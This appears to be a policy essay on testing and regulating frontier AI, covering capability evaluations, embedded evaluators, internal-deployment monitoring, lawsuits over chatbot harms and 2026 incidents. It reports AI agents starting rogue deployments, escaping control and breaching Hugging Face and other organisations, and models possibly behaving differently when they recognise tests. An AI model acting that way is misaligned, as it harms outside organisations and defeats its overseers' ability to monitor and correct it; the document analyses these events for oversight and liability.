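The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI also counts how many steps a model completes, which is more informative than whether it finished. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6.

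AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems. Success on this test does not show that a model could take over a well-defended hospital's computer network, because AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A poor result can also be misleading. The first version failed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself. A short test can also miss rare successes, which matter because a criminal can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten test runs about 60% of the time, but a criminal who made 50 independent attempts with it would have a 92% chance of succeeding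 at least once, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The third kind of measurement tests what people can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence.

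The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result does not show that the models made no difference. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

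Partial progress suggested a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one.

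The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Those models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which newer ones may do less often. People may also now be better at using AI than the participants were, 40% of whom in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

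A regulator that relied on such trials would usually be judging old models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. OpenAI made a claim that June about a newer model's help to novices. No randomised trial had tested that claim, but the 2025 trial does not contradict it.

### When a model recognises a test

When models recognise a test, they may follow their rules more carefully than usual or perform below their real ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, though that does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

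Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving inside the company and told METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. To rule that out, METR would need access to the company's internal systems.

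### How developers apply thresholds

OpenAI applied the same precautionary reasoning to GPT-6 Astra as it had to GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level, in cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

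On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, its highest capability threshold. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. In this case, reaching the highest threshold restricted access to the capability but did not prevent the model's release.

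The phrase "cannot rule out" makes a large practical difference. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on AISI's network attack. The intervals for both versions of Mythos Preview include 50%, so a developer that must act unless it can rule out that rate would have to act on both. If it had to act only after proving that the rate exceeds 50%, it would not have to act on either, even though the second version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The "cannot rule out" wording also gives developers a reason to run more tests, because more attempts can show that a safe model is below the threshold.

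Anthropic has separate categories for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true, because an attacker might get significant help without being able to create a new kind of weapon. But experts must judge how much help is too much, and no single test score can show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trial with novices can't show this either, because it did not study well-resourced attackers.

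Developers also have to monitor their safeguards. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers. During such a gap, the public may be able to use a capability that the developer believes it has blocked, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

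Each company writes its own thresholds, so similar models can get different treatment. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. On AISI's 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A common legal threshold would treat both models alike, but legislators would have to update it as tests become too easy.

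### Embedded evaluators

A developer is best placed to test its own model, but it loses money if the result delays a release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested models too late. They typically examined the final version shortly before release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Apollo does external evaluations itself and would benefit from more access, but its point about timing is sound.

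Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already has a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free use of their models.

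OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
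- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The outside evaluators will have less access than OpenAI's employees. Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds and will choose which staff Apollo can interview, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

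Developers and evaluators have also argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it can approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

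METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary.

| METR's work | What METR could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, including a version without safeguards, its raw reasoning and some internal information | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block conclusions that relied on private information |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
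| AI research at Anthropic, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under terms that predated Anthropic's new arrangement. METR had far more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. That is better than silent editing, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they cannot check.

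Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every agent running inside the company, and an evaluator could then search for agents the monitoring misses. Readers would get a clear answer even if the evidence had to stay private, but a developer could still avoid making claims it expected to fail.

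### Government testers

A government institute has less stake in the results than a developer does, and it can use classified information about real attackers. AISI has tested models since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. But AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It can warn the government and the public about a result, but it cannot order a developer to delay a release.

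Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the model complies with the Act when the developer's documents do not settle this. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its powers to fine developers took effect in August 2026, so there is little experience of how well the system works.

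The Commission would still need people who can test a frontier model well. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and also works with AISI. Governments may therefore rely on many of the same specialists that developers invite inside. If embedded evaluators had a right to report dangerous findings directly to officials, the officials could learn what they lack the access to discover, and could act on it with legal authority that the evaluators lack.

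### Use inside the company

Rules that begin at release can miss months of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal agents may call on other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on, and start training runs that affect later models. No single inspection can capture the combined risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that outside researchers know less about internally deployed systems than about any others.

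METR ran a pilot assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked at rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

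A monitoring law could require developers to log what their internal agents do, report when agents get around controls, and let outsiders try to defeat the monitoring system. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring, and a team from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR's *Updates* reports that both efforts found new vulnerabilities. California's SB 53 requires much less, since its quarterly summaries cover only whatever risk assessments the developer has made.

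### How much AI speeds up AI research

Internal monitoring is especially important if AI begins to accelerate AI research, because models could then improve faster than regulators can write new tests. The evidence so far comes largely from the developers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also decides what counts as leading, so another developer could report a very different figure for similar work.

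People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large.

Outside tests do not measure research speed directly either. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it on five tasks. METR aimed to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, not whether it had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in real work than METR's charts suggest. Tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is often messier. Naam's argument is a good reason to collect workplace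 data, but those data also come from the companies.

Outsiders can reach different conclusions than the developer from the same records. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. By Anthropic's next report, in August, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

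METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. By then, Anthropic had released newer models. A warning system for research automation would have to report much faster. Perhaps every developer could calculate a few figures in the same way each month, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without human correction.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But a useful test has to come before release and include retraining the model to remove its safeguards, as a criminal could.

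Monitoring the leading closed models can give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. If Chinese open models catch up with Anthropic's as fast as Jack Clark predicted, a hospital group that learned of the danger in April 2026 would have until about October 2027 to repair its network before attackers could download a comparable model. Restricting the original developer would extend that time only if it also slowed developers of open models. The warning would help only if officials passed it on to hospitals.

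## What the lawsuits and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Lawsuits and incident reports can show that a kind of harm happens and how, but not how often. People sue only if they connect an injury to an AI system and can find a lawyer, and an organisation may never notice that an AI agent has entered its network. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped together 12 lawsuits over harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. Plaintiffs' filings in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users. These two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the lawsuits leave out injuries that nobody traced to the chatbot and include unproven claims.

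A sudden rise in lawsuits can mislead too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but they coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints.

Complaints also give only one side's account. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a claim, so a plaintiff can get past this stage without having proved anything.

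### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. That October she sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, along with its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google and left to start their own company after Google refused, on safety and fairness grounds, to release it.

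Her claims included strict products liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants replied mainly that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. She noted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so she separated what the chatbots said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about design defects like these, but not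 for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

This distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to a language model. A company can add an age check without changing the model. A model's tendency to encourage a despairing user comes from its weights and appears only in its words, so courts might disagree about whether it is a design defect or expression. The ruling therefore supports claims about missing controls more strongly than claims about what a model says.

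Judge Conway's ruling on negligence supports Ramakrishnan's view, in the dispute with Weil, that negligence can apply to the decision to release a model. The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. She held that, on the facts alleged, they owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. Garcia would still have had to prove that they breached that duty.

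The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. If a higher court held that it was, the ruling could limit both negligence and strict liability claims. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

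Strict products liability would have spared Garcia from proving carelessness, but she would still have had to prove a defect. The change might not have helped her much, because a jury could infer carelessness from the lack of age checks on an app rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Causation would have been just as hard to prove. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who never read a product's warnings loses a failure-to-warn claim, whether it is based on negligence or strict liability. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, and a jury would have had to believe her in either case. New Jersey's A5607 would also have removed the need to prove a defect, but she would still have had to show that the chatbot caused her son's death.

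No jury considered these questions. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The ruling on products is one trial judge's view of Florida law, which judges elsewhere may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

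### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* mainly alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also includes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

The Raines say that Altman brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to compete with Google. They say in their complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), that this "made proper safety testing impossible". They also say that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations.

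OpenAI maintains that it took reasonable precautions, and its answer of 25 November 2025 denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. OpenAI can present those referrals as a working safeguard, while the Raines can argue that a system able to detect the danger so often should have ended the conversations.

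Strict liability would make the length of OpenAI's safety testing less important, because the Raines would not have to prove what longer testing would have changed. Under one California test, OpenAI would have to justify its design once the Raines linked that design to their son's death. Evidence of rushed testing could still increase punitive damages. But strict liability would not settle the dispute over what caused his death.

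The strict liability claims also depend on ChatGPT being a product. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has described it as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims but continue with negligence. OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2026, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that it also argued there that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. That defence would still matter if ChatGPT were a product, because a criminal's decision came between the chatbot and the victims.

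The Raines' case is one of 12 that the Superior Court of California grouped together on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Grouping the cases allows one judge to rule consistently on questions that appeals courts have hardly addressed, but it also delayed the Raines' case, because the order stopped most proceedings until a coordinating judge took over. New cases were still joining the group in late October, and no jury has yet heard the two accounts of OpenAI's testing.

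One new case shows how plaintiffs can use a developer's published rules. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for stopping her medication and that she died as a result. They cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice carries less authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents argue OpenAI therefore knew how to set a firm limit. OpenAI had not yet answered in court. Because the rules were public, the family could argue, without first obtaining internal records, that a safer design was feasible, though a written rule does not prove that a model can reliably follow it.

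Another family has tried to use California's AB 316 to get something close to strict liability. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), their lawyers wrote that if plaintiffs prove an AI product harmed them, "defendants will be liable for that harm". The statute only stops OpenAI from blaming the chatbot's autonomy, so the parents must still prove a defect, carelessness or some other basis for liability.

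### St. Clair v. X.AI

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot, Grok, turn ordinary photographs of her into sexualised images, and that this continued after she objected. The injury in her case is humiliation and distress. Her nine claims include negligence, design defect, manufacturing defect and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk's xAI*. She wants compensation, punitive damages and a court order against xAI.

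The dispute quickly turned to where St. Clair could sue. On the day she filed, xAI moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and sued her in Texas, saying her user agreement required any suit against the company to go to a federal court there (The Independent, *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*). St. Clair called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to a summary in Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). Clough (2026) reports in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* that on 20 October a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit. The ruling allows xAI to pursue its contract claim but does not decide whether Grok was defective or xAI was careless.

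Strict liability would not remove this obstacle, because it changes what a plaintiff must prove but does not affect which court hears the case. Someone who had never opened an account with X or xAI would be in a better position, because she would not have agreed to such terms.

Proving carelessness may not be St. Clair's hardest task. If she proves that xAI knew about the images and let Grok continue making them, a jury could easily find negligence. The day before she sued, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing where that is illegal. The change suggests that a safer design was possible, although American courts limit the use of later improvements to prove fault.

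The kind of harm St. Clair suffered is a larger problem, because negligence and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities both offer little protection against distress alone. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress fits her injury better, but it requires outrageous conduct, and Garcia's similar claim failed on that point. The manufacturing defect claim is also awkward. It is hard to say how Grok departed from its design, because its users presumably all had the same model and it did what they asked.

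### How long the breaches took to come to light

In the summer of 2026, several developers' systems caused trouble for organisations that were not their customers. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

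On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that malware from one model ran on 15 systems. Another incident, in June, involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

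| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | The Australian government received notice on 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 3 days from the end of the attack to disclosure; 7 days to OpenAI's finding |
| Anthropic's tests | During tests dating back to April 2026 | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | At least 91 days from the earliest faulty test |

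The Medicare delay is the time until the victim received notice, while Anthropic's is the time until public disclosure. A developer may tell a victim privately before it publishes anything.

OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had identified the attackers as its own agents. The Anthropic breaches also suggest slow detection if they happened one after another, since discovering the first one promptly should have prevented the rest. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

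The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during tests of what the models could do. A law that required more hacking tests with safeguards switched off could therefore cause more such accidents. Such a law would need to set standards for isolating and monitoring the models during tests, as well as for measuring the results.

### What developers had to disclose

California's SB 53 was in force during all these incidents. But it would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic to report its breaches, only if they fell under the law's narrow category for models that deceive their developer. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

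The EU's Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, may have required more. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to tell European officials. But it is less clear how the Code applies to an attack by models that a company is testing internally.

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when the time limit begins. A 72-hour limit starting at the access to the Medicare portal would have required notice by 21 June, but if the limit started when the developer discovered the access, a developer that discovered it only in September could still have reported on time. A short deadline therefore achieves little unless the law also requires developers to look for breaches.

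Under these rules, reports go to officials, not to the organisation whose computers a model has entered. That organisation needs the information most urgently, because it may have to close a security hole or warn its own users. It also cannot sue a developer it has not identified. A separate duty to notify victims would help with both problems without requiring the developer to publish details that criminals could use.

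### Who would owe compensation

OpenAI filled every role in the Hugging Face attack, so no other company was an obvious candidate to share the cost. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care to contain its agents. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted to losses of control. If any of these happened before July, the escape would have been easier to foresee. OpenAI could answer that its precautions were reasonable given what it knew.

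Those precautions would not matter under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, and OpenAI's report would supply much of the evidence. Hugging Face might still struggle to recover lost business if a court treated the harm as purely financial. Strict products liability would probably not help, because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone.

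The choice of rule might matter less for the Anthropic breaches. If a jury agreed that someone had set up the tests incorrectly, it could easily find negligence. If an outside tester had made the mistake, the victims might have claims against both companies. However, the owners of the 15 affected systems might each have lost less than a lawsuit would cost. Strict liability would make such a suit cheaper, but perhaps still not worth bringing.

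Australian law would probably decide who pays in the Medicare portal case. Under either negligence or strict liability, the government would need to show a loss that the law recognises. The cost of investigating and securing the portal might qualify, but if the system only viewed information, the amount could be small compared with the public's concern about privacy.

### Official inquiries

Government officials can act as well as victims. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and his public nuisance claim does not depend on Hugging Face also suing. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry in September, according to Axios (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026).

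The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack and was not prompted by the attack, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026).

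Independent investigators worked faster than the courts. On 26 August, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research published reports on it, as did OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that they found about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The independent reports gave the public more than OpenAI's own account, but they relied on OpenAI's cooperation.

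### Laws that begin at catastrophe

The harms in the three lawsuits and the known losses from the breaches are all far below the thresholds for catastrophic harm. The ARCH Act would therefore have left almost all these victims with only the claims they already have, unless a court decided that a breach had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Its strict liability rule might go unused for years, and courts would have to interpret it for the first time after a disaster.

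A high threshold is easier to defend for liability than for reporting. Ramakrishnan argues that making developers pay for every misuse of a chatbot could discourage useful features. Reporting costs far less, and a minor breach can reveal a weakness that would matter more in a stronger model. A legislature could require developers to report whenever one of their agents enters an outsider's computer without permission, even if the agent does no damage. Some reports would be trivial, but officials could sort them by severity.

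Strict liability could also start at a lower threshold for accidents during internal testing. The developer chooses the test, controls the computers and decides which safeguards to switch off, and an accident can happen without any customer or criminal being involved. Ramakrishnan's concern about useful features applies less here, because a developer could reduce its liability by isolating the test better, without making the released model less helpful. The developer might instead run fewer tests, so the law would have to require the important ones. The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and Murphy, would also cover smaller hacking incidents, but would hold a developer liable only if it had failed to use reasonable safeguards.

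Weil's plan for punitive damages depends on smaller cases like these reaching judgment or settling for amounts that reflect the wider danger. Garcia's settlement ended her case before a jury could consider damages. If developers settle most near misses early, they may still pay for some of the risk they created, but courts will produce few public estimates of that risk for insurers and other developers to use.

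## How these instruments compare with licensing, pauses and bans

Strict liability, disclosure and testing let a developer proceed by default, whereas licences, pauses and bans can make it wait until somebody finds a reason to let it proceed. How far a government should go in making developers wait depends on whether the possible harm is reversible and how well officials can judge the danger in advance.

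### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted the weaker of two versions of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. A legislature that accepts this can regulate frontier AI before anyone has proved that a catastrophe is likely, but the regulation could be as mild as a reporting duty.

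Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, whoever wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. Drug approval works this way. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes how US regulators require extensive trials before a company can sell a drug, then continued surveillance because trials can't reveal every side effect. It also lists the usual criticisms, including that the principle lacks a sound logical basis and can stifle innovation or justify protectionism. The logical problem is that caution carries risks too, since patients may die waiting for a drug that works.

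The case for precaution is stronger when a decision cannot be reversed, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a model would bring the public $100 million of benefits a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it would also do $500 million of harm a year. A year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous.

- Publishing the weights now has an expected value of $500 million: $1 billion of benefits minus 10% of $5 billion.
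- Waiting a year is worth $810 million, because the public loses one year of benefits but never gets the dangerous model.
- Offering the model as a hosted service during the year of testing is worth $860 million, because the developer can withdraw it if the tests go badly.

Precaution is worthwhile when releasing a model's weights but not when offering the model as a hosted service, so a rule that treated both alike would be wrong for one of them. Precaution would also be worthwhile for the hosted service if a single year of use could cause a catastrophe.

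### The restrictions proposed for frontier AI

A licence requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic's chief executive called for something close to this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In a passage quoted in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, he compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs and proposes an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead.

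By November the proposal also covered training and internal use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main ones. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns.

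A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for offshore oil platforms. OpenAI proposed a similar test on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

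OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's essay also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

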